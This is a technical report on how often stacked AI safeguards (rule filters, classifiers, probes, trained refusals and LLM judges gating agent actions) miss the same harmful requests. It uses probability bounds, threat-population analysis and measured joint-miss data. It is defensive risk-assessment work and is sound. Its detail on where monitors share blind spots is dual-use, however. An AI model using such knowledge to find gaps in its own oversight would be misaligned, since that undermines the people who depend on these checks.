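# Choosing dependence assumptions for AI safeguards that face accidental, casual and determined threats

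## Safeguard stacks, their users, and what a dependence assumption does

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually put several safeguards between a harmful request and a harmful answer, because one safeguard may catch what another misses. The protection they provide together depends on how often each one fails and whether they fail on the same requests. If two safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten, the pair misses one in a hundred when their failures are independent, but one in ten when both fail on exactly the same requests, in which case the second safeguard adds nothing. Measuring each safeguard's miss rate separately can't distinguish these cases. For a service that receives a million harmful requests a year, the first case would mean 10,000 harmful answers and the second 100,000.

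A dependence assumption is what an analyst supposes about how much safeguards' misses overlap when nobody has measured it. Analysts usually assume independence and multiply the miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if safeguards fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of those rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives an example with two safeguards that check AI agents' actions. A set of fixed rules misses 13.4% of the dangerous actions and an AI judge misses 10.5%, so independence predicts that about 1.4% get past both. This independence has had little testing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that work on language-model security consistently recommends stacking safeguards, usually on the grounds that the mechanisms look different from one another.

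### What a stack contains

In this report, a layer is a single safeguard, and the stack is all the layers that a request and its answer pass through. A rule filter matches patterns in the text. A classifier is a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The model's trained refusal is also a layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of how it prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers, classifiers that read activations, and offline detection of abuse. Anthropic has a similar list for its Fable 5 model: classifiers, safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. Offline monitoring can get an abuser's account closed, but only after the answer has gone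 out, so this report leaves it out of the calculations.

A miss is a harmful request or answer that a layer lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share of harmful requests that every layer lets through. Some layers can hand a request to a human reviewer, and Yang points out that whether this counts as a miss depends on whether a reviewer is there to deal with it.

A miss rate also depends on which requests are tested. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so their refusal layers missed 8.5% and 41%. These figures don't measure how often the layers miss requests from people who have never heard of a jailbreak.

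### Who sends the requests

Those people differ in what they want and how they react to a refusal. Three threat populations cover most of this variation. A threat population is a group of request sources that behave alike.

An accidental source sends a request that would cause harm if answered, but is not trying to get past a safeguard. For example, someone with a bad back asks how far above the labelled dose of a painkiller they can safely go. An answer that confidently gives a number could injure them, and they do not know that a safeguard is involved.

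Casual misusers want the harmful answer. For example, a teenager who has fallen out with a classmate asks for help getting into the classmate's account, rewords the request a couple of times after a refusal, and gives up without ever studying how the safeguards work.

A determined attacker studies the safeguards. For example, a criminal group that wants working malware might record what the service refuses and keep changing its requests until one passes every layer.

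People fall into these groups according to how they behave towards the safeguards, not how much they know about the harmful subject, so an experienced chemist can be a casual misuser. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks makes a similar distinction. It scores how far a jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities in cybersecurity separately from how much skill with language models it takes to use. The wording of a request also doesn't always show what kind of user sent it. Anthropic puts penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) in a "high-risk dual use" category, where only the person's identity and authorisation separate the legitimate request from the harmful one.

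### What two miss rates leave open

Take a stack of two layers, either of which can block a request on its own. One has a miss rate p₁ = 0.1 and the other p₂ = 0.2. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, one layer misses 100 and the other misses 200. The requests that both miss must all be among the 100, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed 0.1. It can be as low as zero, if the 100 and the 200 have no request in common. In general:

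max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The lower limit rises above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than one, because then some of the layers' misses must overlap. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, credits bounds of this kind to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The upper limit extends to any number of layers, as long as each can block alone, so the stack misses no more than its best layer does. Worst-case dependence means setting the joint miss rate equal to this upper limit.

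Assuming independence gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, one point in a range from 0 to 0.1. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) covers the general problem, in which an analyst knows something about each input to a risk model but little about how the inputs depend on each other. Its method holds the individual distributions fixed and searches over every joint distribution compatible with them. In the worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence understated the range of plausible outcomes.

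To place a stack somewhere inside the range, an analyst needs a measure of coupling, the degree to which layers miss the same requests beyond what independence predicts. The common one is φ (phi). Write down a 1 for every request a layer misses and a 0 for every request it catches, do the same for the other layer, and φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. The joint miss rate then follows exactly:

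joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12φ. The layers are independent when φ is zero and coupled when it is positive. When φ is negative, each layer does better on the cases the other misses. At φ = 0.3 the joint miss rate is 0.056, nearly three times the 0.02 expected under independence.

φ is easy to misread for two reasons. First, it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2, its maximum is about 0.67, and a φ of 0.5 means a joint miss rate of 0.08, three quarters of the way from independence (0.02) to the worst case (0.1). Yang therefore reports φ next to its attainable maximum. Second, a small φ matters a great deal when the layers have low miss rates. If two layers each miss 1% and are independent, they jointly miss 0.01%. If φ is 0.1, which most fields would call a weak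 correlation, they jointly miss about 0.11%, eleven times as much.

The formula also requires that both layers judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a deployed stack runs its layers in sequence, so a layer that rewrites or adds to the prompt changes what the next layer receives. They also note that coupling shrinks the gain from a second layer but does not remove it, provided the second layer blocks anything that the first admits. In the example with φ = 0.3, adding the weaker layer still cuts the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.056.

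When a stack has three or more layers, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all the layers fail together. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, constructs two cases in which each of three components fails half the time and every pair has a correlation (φ) of 0.08. All three fail together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other, compared with 12.5% if the failures were independent.

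Reliability engineers met the same difficulty with backup pumps and duplicate sensors, where a single flood or a single maintenance error can disable every copy at once. Their usual intermediate assumption is the beta factor, which Yang defines as the conditional probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. In its simplest form, for two channels that each fail at rate p, a fraction β of the failures comes from a shared cause and the rest are independent:

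joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 0.1, β = 0 gives 0.01 and β = 1 gives 0.1. A β of 0.1 gives 0.018, almost double the independent figure. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language-model tools for penetration testing, uses a similar mixing parameter to set how often a second-stage judge repeats the first stage's mistake. When that parameter is at its maximum, the judge contributes nothing. Such parameters are convenient, but someone still has to choose their values, and in Yang's measurements some pairs of layers are near independence and others are far from it.

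### When coupling helps

All of this assumed that any layer can block a request by itself. Many services save compute with a cascade, in which a layer that needs little compute screens everything and passes only what it flags to a layer that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built. A probe checks every exchange with the model and escalates the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The paper describes OpenAI's arrangement as a variant that starts with a fast topic filter. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) pairs a probe with a prompted model that needs more compute, and two thresholds control how much of the traffic goes to that model.

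A simple cascade blocks a request only if both layers flag it, so a miss by either layer lets a harmful request through. The checking layer sees only the requests that the screening layer flags. The cascade's miss rate is p₁ + p₂ minus the overlap, where p₂ is the share of harmful requests that the checking layer would miss if it saw them all. Here, for given p₁ and p₂, a larger overlap helps the defender by lowering the miss rate. Of the same 1,000 requests, suppose 100 escape the screen and 200 would get past the checker. The cascade misses 200 if the 100 are among the 200, and 300 if the two groups are separate. The worst case is the sum of the two rates (capped at one), which occurs when the misses never coincide.

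| How the misses fall (p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.2) | Miss rate if either layer can block | Miss rate if both layers must flag |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 0.30 |
| Independent | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Coupled, φ = 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.244 |
| All of the better layer's misses are shared | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Li proves the result for any number of components, under a condition called association, which is stronger than requiring every pair to be positively correlated. Under association, a system is at least as likely to fail as independence predicts if every component has to fail, and at most as likely if one failure is enough. Li illustrates this with two components that each fail 5% of the time and have a correlation of 0.298, the average measured in a network-intrusion pipeline. Compared with independence, the chance that both fail, which defeats a blocking stack, rises from 0.25% to about 1.67%,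 a factor of nearly seven. The chance that at least one fails, which defeats a cascade, drops from 9.75% to about 8.3%, a reduction of about 15%. Getting the dependence wrong therefore usually matters much more in a blocking stack.

The opposite is true of false alarms. When any layer can block a request, layers that wrongly block the same harmless requests annoy fewer users than layers that wrongly block different ones.

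Real systems do not fit this division neatly. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe judges an escalated exchange by a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's, so a high probe score can make up for a low classifier score. They also note that a screening layer can flag generously, because a flag only sends the exchange to a second check. Flagging generously keeps the screening layer's miss rate low, which brings the sum of the two layers' miss rates close to the checking layer's rate alone.

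Most services also put a cascade beside the model's own refusal, which can block a request by itself. Suppose the refusal misses 40% of harmful requests, the cascade's screen misses 10% and its checker misses 20%. The cascade misses a request if either the screen or the checker does, so it can miss at most 30%. The highest possible joint miss rate is the smaller of 40% and 30%, which is 30%. An analyst who took the best single layer as the worst case would get 10%, a third of the true maximum. Analysts therefore need to know how the layers are arranged before they can call a dependence assumption cautious.

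Who sends the requests also affects how well a dependence assumption works. People asking about painkillers send a more or less fixed mix of questions, so the layers' miss rates stay about the same, and assuming total overlap between the misses may overstate the risk tenfold, as it would for the two safeguards at the start. A determined attacker changes the mix of requests, and so changes the miss rates that the bounds take as given. Pooling the two groups can also create dependence between the layers' misses that is absent within each group. Developers already separate their users in other ways. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and tests the model both on challenging production requests and on requests written by adversarial testers. Anyone estimating the risk of such a service has to decide whether to make one dependence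 assumption for all sources of requests or separate ones for accidental sources, casual misusers and determined attackers.

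## How mixing populations creates dependence, and how separating them tightens the bound

When a risk estimate pools accidental sources, casual misusers and determined attackers, multiplying the layers' pooled miss rates may give a figure that is far too low, and taking the best layer's pooled miss rate as the worst case may give one that is too high. An invented example with two layers, either of which can block a request, shows both errors.

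Layer A is a classifier that flags dangerous subject matter. It catches nearly all the plainly worded questions that accidental sources send, but does badly against determined attackers. Layer B is the model's own refusal. It misses more accidental requests than A does, because nothing in them suggests bad intent, but fewer requests from casual and determined sources. Each population's weight is its share of harmful requests. Weighting by harm instead would change the totals.

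| Population | Weight | A misses | B misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Casual | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Determined | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average | | 0.079 | 0.1125 | 0.0267 | 0.0565 |

An analyst who doesn't separate the populations sees only the pooled miss rates, 0.079 and 0.1125. Assuming independence, the analyst multiplies them and predicts about 8,900 harmful answers per million harmful requests. The worst case is the smaller rate, which gives 79,000. Separating the populations changes these predictions to 26,700 and 56,500.

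### Independent layers that look coupled

We first assume that the layers are independent within each population, so that among determined attackers, for example, a miss by A makes a miss by B no more likely. The joint miss rate is then 0.0267, three times the product of the pooled miss rates, although the layers share no flaw. The difference arises because determined attackers send 5% of all requests but about half of those that get past A, and B misses 60% of what they send. B therefore misses 34% of the requests that get past A, compared with 11% of all requests. An analyst with only the pooled data would find a φ of 0.21 and could easily attribute it to a shared blind spot.

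For the general formula, let wᵢ be the weight of population i, aᵢ and bᵢ the miss rates of A and B in it, and p₁ and p₂ their pooled miss rates. Under independence within populations, the joint miss rate is Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ. Write each aᵢ as p₁ + (aᵢ − p₁) and each bᵢ as p₂ + (bᵢ − p₂), and multiply out. Two of the four terms vanish, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. This remains:

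Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ = p₁p₂ + Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − p₁)(bᵢ − p₂)

The last sum is the covariance of the two layers' miss rates across populations. It is positive when the populations that are hard for one layer are mostly hard for the other. In the example it is 0.0178, and determined attackers contribute 0.0176. Casual misusers reduce it slightly, because A's miss rate on them is above its average and B's is below its average.

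Real layers will seldom be independent within a population. If cᵢ is the amount by which the joint miss rate in population i exceeds aᵢbᵢ, the full formula is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − p₁)(bᵢ − p₂) + Σ wᵢcᵢ

This is the law of total covariance, applied to misses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) state it in *Modelling software design diversity* for a safety system with two separately written programs, either of which can shut down an industrial plant. They divide the demands on the system into classes, or subdomains, which can depend on a demand's circumstances as well as its content. Two identical demands can fall into different classes if one arrives during production and the other during maintenance. Threat populations can be treated as classes in the same way, since a casual misuser and a determined attacker may send the same words.

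Measurements of real layers suggest that mixing matters. In Yang's data, the rule layer missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in one collection of test cases and 52.9% in another, so the combined miss rate depends heavily on how many cases come from each. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easily an attack could elicit each harmful behaviour from an unprotected model. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between layers in pairs without the guard classifier. Yang made a similar calculation for pairs of AI judges and got between 31.8% and 61.8%, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss. Both studies compared test cases rather than users, so they don't show how much of the dependence between layers in a live service comes from its threat populations.

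### Shared and opposite difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied an extreme version of this problem, in which every input is in effect its own population. They wanted to know whether programs that separate teams write to the same specification fail independently. Their model has a function θ(x), the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose program would get input x wrong. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

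joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate of a single program. A variance is never negative, so assuming independence gives the lowest possible figure in this model. That assumption is correct only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

Assuming independence can produce a very large error when most inputs are easy. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five kinds of demand. The most common kind makes up 99% of demands, and none of the possible programs fail on it. Between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the other four. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034%. The true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. The same problem arises for a service that receives mostly easy requests and a few very hard ones.

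John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program through a million tests and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Even so, Littlewood and colleagues point out that systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version.

The result that assuming independence is always optimistic depends on the same inputs being hard for both programs. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, and if it is negative, two programs fail together less often than independence predicts. This happens with layers A and B when determined attackers are excluded, because A does worse on casual misusers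 than on accidental sources, and B does the opposite. With accidental and casual requests kept in the same 70:25 proportion, assuming independence within each population gives a joint failure rate of 0.0028, which is below the 0.0036 obtained by multiplying the pooled rates.

In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The one negative case they mention came from an experiment with deliberately planted faults, which they call rather contrived. One obstacle was that estimating a difficulty function takes many programs written by the same method. Estimation is easier with threat populations, because the analyst needs only the miss rates of the two layers in use, on each population's requests.

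Overlap within a population is harder to see. Casual misusers ask about many subjects in many ways, and some of their requests are probably hard for every layer to catch, which would make cᵢ positive. Littlewood and colleagues expect the same within their classes of demand. They therefore suggest that a regulator calculate the joint failure rate assuming independence within classes and use it as a claim limit, the lowest rate that anyone may claim for the system. In the example, the limit would be 0.0267.

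Two layers with different weaknesses don't always make a better pair than two with similar weaknesses. Suppose the service replaced A with a separately built layer that had the same miss rates as B. The new layer's pooled miss rate would be 0.1125, compared with 0.079 for A. Yet under independence within populations, the new pair's joint miss rate would be 0.0256, slightly lower than that of A and B, because the new layer performs better than A against the determined attackers who account for most of the joint misses.

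### A worst case for each population

All the figures that assume independence within populations are still guesses about how much the safeguards' misses overlap. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) surveyed the research on paired programs and found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between their failures. An analyst can more easily set an upper limit on the joint miss rate by taking the worst case, min(aᵢ, bᵢ), in each population and averaging the results.

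That average never exceeds the pooled worst case. In every population, min(aᵢ, bᵢ) is at most aᵢ, so its weighted average is at most p₁. It is also at most bᵢ, so its weighted average is at most p₂. Therefore:

Σ wᵢ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The proof works for any number of layers in a blocking stack.

In the example, the left side is 0.014 + 0.0125 + 0.03 = 0.0565 and the right side is 0.079. The right side is 0.0225 higher because it uses A's miss rate for all three groups, although B misses fewer requests from casual misusers and determined attackers. A misses 10% of casual requests and B only 5%, so B must catch at least half of the casual requests that get past A, which lowers the bound by 0.0125. B must also catch at least a quarter of the determined attackers' requests that get past A, which lowers it by another 0.01. The joint miss rate therefore can't reach 0.079, because B would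 have to miss every request that A misses.

The other gap, from 0.0267 to 0.0565, comes from not knowing how much the misses overlap within each population. Four fifths of it comes from accidental and casual requests, for which the worst case is ten times the independent figure. For determined attackers, the worst case of 0.60 is closer to the independent figure of 0.48, because layers that miss this often must overlap considerably. If the miss rates stay the same, measuring the overlap on accidental and casual requests would narrow this estimate more than measuring it on attacks.

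The forced overlap also raises the lower limit, which is zero when calculated from the pooled rates alone. If two layers miss 80% and 60% of the same set of requests, at least 40% of those requests must be missed by both, which contributes 0.02 to the total. Assuming independence with the pooled rates gave 0.0089, which is too low to be possible with these miss rates. In a cascade of A and B, the forced overlap would lower the worst case from 0.1915 to 0.1715.

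Separating the populations doesn't tighten the bound when the same layer is best in all of them. If B missed 12% of casual requests and 85% of determined ones, A would be best in every population and both methods would give 0.079, however much the populations differed. The bound tightens most when the layers have opposite strengths. Suppose two populations have equal weight, and one layer misses 1% of the first and 50% of the second, while the other layer does the reverse. Each layer then has a pooled miss rate of 25.5%, so the pooled worst case is also 25.5%, while assuming independence on the pooled rates gives 6.5%. The worst cases for the separate populations average 1%, so the cautious method gives a lower figure here than the supposedly optimistic one.

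Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, describe applying a worst case for each subdomain to data from an experiment on fault-tolerant software. For some patterns of use, the bound was lower than the product of the two versions' overall failure rates. Popov, Strigini, May and Kuball (2003), in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, developed these subdomain bounds. They found that the bounds depend heavily on how failure rates vary between subdomains and on how finely the data record that variation. In some cases, an assessor can show an upper bound very close to a system's true failure probability before the system goes into operation.

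Statisticians use the same method to study treatments, because nobody can observe one person both with and without a treatment. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) computes bounds for people with the same recorded characteristics and then averages them, which cannot loosen either limit. *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that fewer joint distributions fit every group's separate rates than fit the overall rates alone, and that the range shrinks noticeably when the rates differ between groups.

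*Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) shows that the averaged upper limit equals the true value when dependence is as strong as possible inside every group. For safeguards, this means that in each population, the other layer also misses everything the better layer misses. The miss rates don't rule this out, so 0.0565 is the lowest upper limit that the rates in the table allow. An analyst who knows more may be able to narrow the limits, since *Adding covariates to bounds* (2025) shows that assumptions about how the groups relate to the outcomes often give narrower limits than averaging does.

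### When some of the rates are missing

An analyst may have detailed figures for one layer but only a pooled miss rate for the other. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) faced this problem in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, which examines a nuclear reactor's protection system. They could estimate hardware failure rates for each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but had only an overall failure rate for the software in one of the two channels. Their method assigns the software's failures first to the type of demand on which the other channel's hardware fails most often, then to the next worst type, and so on until all the failures are assigned.

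In the example, if only B's pooled rate of 0.1125 is available, the joint miss rate is highest when B misses every request from determined attackers and a quarter of those from casual misusers. These account for 0.05 and 0.0625 of B's pooled rate. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.04 + 0.00625, or about 0.046. This calculation requires A and B to miss independently within each population. Otherwise, B's misses could cover all of A's, and the limit would return to 0.079. Bishop and colleagues add that if one channel's failure rate did not vary between types of demand, the two channels would fail independently, however the other's rate varied.

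Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, used the extremes of difficulty to bound how often two programs fail together. Their bounds apply to programs that have the same difficulty function and fail independently on any given input. For two safeguards that meet these conditions, if h is the highest miss rate in any population, l is the lowest and p is the pooled rate, the joint miss rate is at most hp. If the analyst also knows l, it is at most (h + l)p − hl.

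Suppose layer A had a separately built partner with the same miss rate in each population. Someone who knew only the pooled miss rate would have to allow for a joint miss rate of up to 0.079. Also knowing the highest population rate, 0.80, lowers that limit to 0.063, and knowing the lowest, 0.02, as well lowers it to 0.049. If all three populations' rates are known and the layers miss independently within each population, the joint miss rate is 0.035.

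When only the ratio k between the highest and lowest rates is known, Bishop and Strigini get a limit of (k + 1)²/(4k) times the independent figure. In their failure data for around 3,000 versions of a fairly simple program, difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 across inputs, a ratio of 2.25. On average, two versions would therefore fail together at most 1.17 times as often as independence predicts. Layer A's miss rates have a ratio of 40, which gives a multiplier of about 10.5, provided the pooled miss rate is below about 5%. Variation in difficulty can therefore have a large effect when some inputs come from attackers, even if it has little effect on a program with ordinary inputs.

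### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these results treat the miss rates within each population as fixed, although determined attackers can push theirs up.

The results also require the analyst to know which population sent each request. Mislabeling some requests need not make the bound wrong, because any division of the requests gives a valid bound if the weights and the miss rates come from the same division. Poor labels only mix the populations again. If the labels were completely random, every group would have the pooled miss rates and the bound would return to 0.079.

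Taking the miss rates and the weights from different places is riskier. For example, a company might measure miss rates in tests with hired attackers but guess the weights for its live traffic. If determined attackers really sent 10% of harmful requests and accidental sources sent 65%, the separate worst case would be 0.0855, and the true joint miss rate could be well above 0.0565.

Dividing the requests into smaller groups also leaves smaller samples, which tend to make the worst case calculated separately for each group too low. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of a population's requests, and the analyst tests each layer on its own sample of 20. The lower of the two measured rates will average about 6%, because it comes from whichever layer happened to miss fewer requests in its sample. Averaging over many small groups does not remove this error, because the estimate tends to be too low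 in all of them.

Littlewood and colleagues note in *Design Diversity* that point estimates mislead when testers have seen few failures or none, and that an assessor can compute the same bounds from confidence limits instead. But at the same observed miss rate, a smaller group has a higher upper limit. A layer that misses 2 of 20 requests has a 95% upper limit of about 28%, while one that misses 100 of 1,000 has an upper limit of about 12%. An analyst who split 1,000 test requests into fifty groups could easily end up with a looser bound than the pooled one.

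## How often layers miss the same harmful request when nobody is attacking

An analyst who has a good estimate of every layer's miss rate in every population must still assume something about how the misses overlap. Yang measured that overlap in October 2026 for gates on AI agents. An agent is a model that can run commands and use other software, and a gate is a safeguard that checks each action before it runs. No attacker adapted to the gates, so the results apply more to accidental sources and a casual misuser's first attempt than to determined attackers.

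Yang ran 1,119 test actions through five layers. Of these actions, 560 were dangerous and should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules, each a pattern to match in the action's text. The other four were general-purpose chat models acting as judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Yang showed the judges each action but hid its human-written description, because in 126 of the 560 dangerous cases the description contained a word that gave the threat away.

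The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 8 of the same actions (1.4%), and they both missed 7 (1.3%). Haiku missed 59 dangerous actions, as many as Opus. If Haiku's and Opus's misses were independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions (1.1%), but they both missed 29 (5.2%).

Under worst-case dependence, each pair would jointly miss 59 harmful requests, the number the best layer misses alone. That is about eight times the actual number for the rules and Opus, where assuming independence is nearly right. For the two judges, it is twice the actual number, which is almost five times what independence predicts.

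Because there were only seven joint misses, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus is wide, from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The worst case could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 21 times the true rate.

### When a layer sends the action to a person

Besides allowing, warning or blocking, a layer could return "review", which hands the action to a person. Yang had no data on what that person would do, so he or she calculated everything twice, once counting a review as a catch and once as a miss. The figures above count it as a catch.

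Whether a "review" verdict counts as a catch or a miss matters most for GPT-5.5, which returned it on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges returned it on 2 to 17 actions, and the rules on 3. If reviews count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions (1.4%) and was by far the most accurate layer. Counting them as misses raises its total to 55 (9.8%), close to Opus's.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed between the two counts, each time because counting reviews as catches had favoured GPT-5.5. The first was about its accuracy. Second, it had seemed more independent than the other judges, but its correlation with them rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33, in line with the rest. Third, pairing it with a Claude model had seemed clearly better than pairing two Claude models, but about half of that advantage disappeared. Fourth, when added to the three Claude judges,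 it had seemed to catch 21 actions that they all missed, but it had blocked only 13 and sent the other 8 for review. Fifth, on one of the three collections of test actions, stacks of rules plus a judge were significantly better than stacks of two judges in 6 of 12 comparisons under the first count and in all 12 under the second. Some of these are changes of size more than reversals, but they would still affect which layer a company buys.

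The choice of count also affects how accurate a dependence assumption is. Under the first count, GPT-5.5 and Haiku jointly missed 6 actions. The worst case was 8, the number GPT-5.5 missed by itself, which is a third too high. Under the second count, they jointly missed 31, and the worst case of 55 was about 1.8 times the actual number. In a company without reviewers, a layer that often asks for review can look strong under the first count while stopping little.

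### How many independent layers a stack is worth

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each missed a share g, they would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed rate and solving for n gives:

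equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, with reviews counted as catches, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, which gives 1.32. On this logarithmic scale, the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. The value for the rules and Opus is 2.06, slightly above the 2 expected under independence, because they had one fewer joint miss than independence predicts.

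Total overlap doesn't always give a value of 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best layer, so the lowest possible value is:

floor = ln(best layer's miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. The floor matters a great deal when a layer is very weak. Yang also tried a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, but the floors were between 1.83 and 1.88, so these scores are little evidence that the two layers were nearly independent.

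When reviews are counted as misses, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, above floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09, above floors of 1.01 to 1.09. The table also counts reviews as misses, and compares the number of joint misses, out of 560, that each assumption predicts with the number that occurred.

| Stack | Worst-case dependence | Observed | Independence | Equivalent layers |
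|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + Opus | 61 | 7 | 8.5 | 2.09 |
| Rules + Haiku | 76 | 14 | 10.6 | 1.86 |
| Haiku + Opus | 61 | 35 | 8.3 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 55 | 27 | 6.0 | 1.34 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 61 | 53 | 11.7 | 1.22 |
| All four judges | 55 | 19 | 0.16 | 1.65 |
| Rules + all four judges | 55 | 2 | 0.02 | 2.77 |

For the six pairs of judges, the worst-case estimate was 1.2 to 2 times too high, and the estimate assuming independence was 3 to 4.6 times too low. For the four pairs that included the rules, the worst-case estimate was 5 to 9 times too high, and the independence estimate was off by at most about a third.

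Both assumptions become less accurate as layers are added. For all four judges together, the worst-case estimate was nearly three times too high. The independence estimate was about 120 times too low, because each extra multiplication again treats the judges' misses as unrelated. The last row is based on two joint misses, so it shows only the rough size of the errors.

A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted how many of the dangerous actions missed by all three judges another layer caught. Over the four trios, the rules caught 86, a fourth judge caught 22, and the blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own caught nine. Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The rules' total stayed at 86, because at least one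 judge in every trio already caught each action that the new rules caught.

### How far the near-independence can be trusted

Yang's data revealed no coupling between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but they didn't establish independence. Using criteria fixed before the calculation, Yang tested whether the odds of a judge missing an action differed by less than a factor of two depending on whether the rules had missed it. No pair passed after correction for testing four pairs. For the rules and GPT-5.5, with reviews counted as catches, the 90% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10, which is consistent with anything from a helpful negative dependence to a strong positive one. All four pairs passed a looser test, a correlation below 0.30, but Yang discarded that test because a pair of judges whose misses were clearly coupled also passed it.

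The rules also had an advantage on most of the test. Of the 560 dangerous actions, 129 came from the collection the developers had used to tune the rules, and another 344 came from a collection whose misses had prompted them to add rules. The added rules made little difference to the dependence. On the second collection, the pairs were worth 1.67 to 1.74 layers before the additions and 1.66 to 1.82 after.

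The remaining 87 cases came mostly from cloud and infrastructure work that the default rules didn't cover, which is why the rules missed 52.9% of them even though nobody was attempting evasion. Pairs of rules and a judge were worth 1.75 to 2.05 layers, but their floors were 1.54 to 1.73, and there were too few cases to distinguish them from pairs of judges. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would stop only about half of what its partner let through. An estimate that assumed independence and applied the overall miss rate of 13.4% to such work would be about four times too low because of the miss rate alone. The worst-case estimate would avoid this error as long as the judge, the better layer, kept its own miss rate.

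Yang also ran 558 risky pieces of code from another research team's collection past the rules and three judges, and the results were weaker still. If reviews count as misses, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale from the floor to the independence of two full layers, pairs that included the rules were a little under halfway up, and pairs of judges were less than a fifth of the way. Some of this coupling comes from code that is hard for every layer to recognise. The dependence assumption also matters less when layers miss this much. For the rules and a judge, the worst-case rate at which both miss is only 1.3 times the rate under independence.

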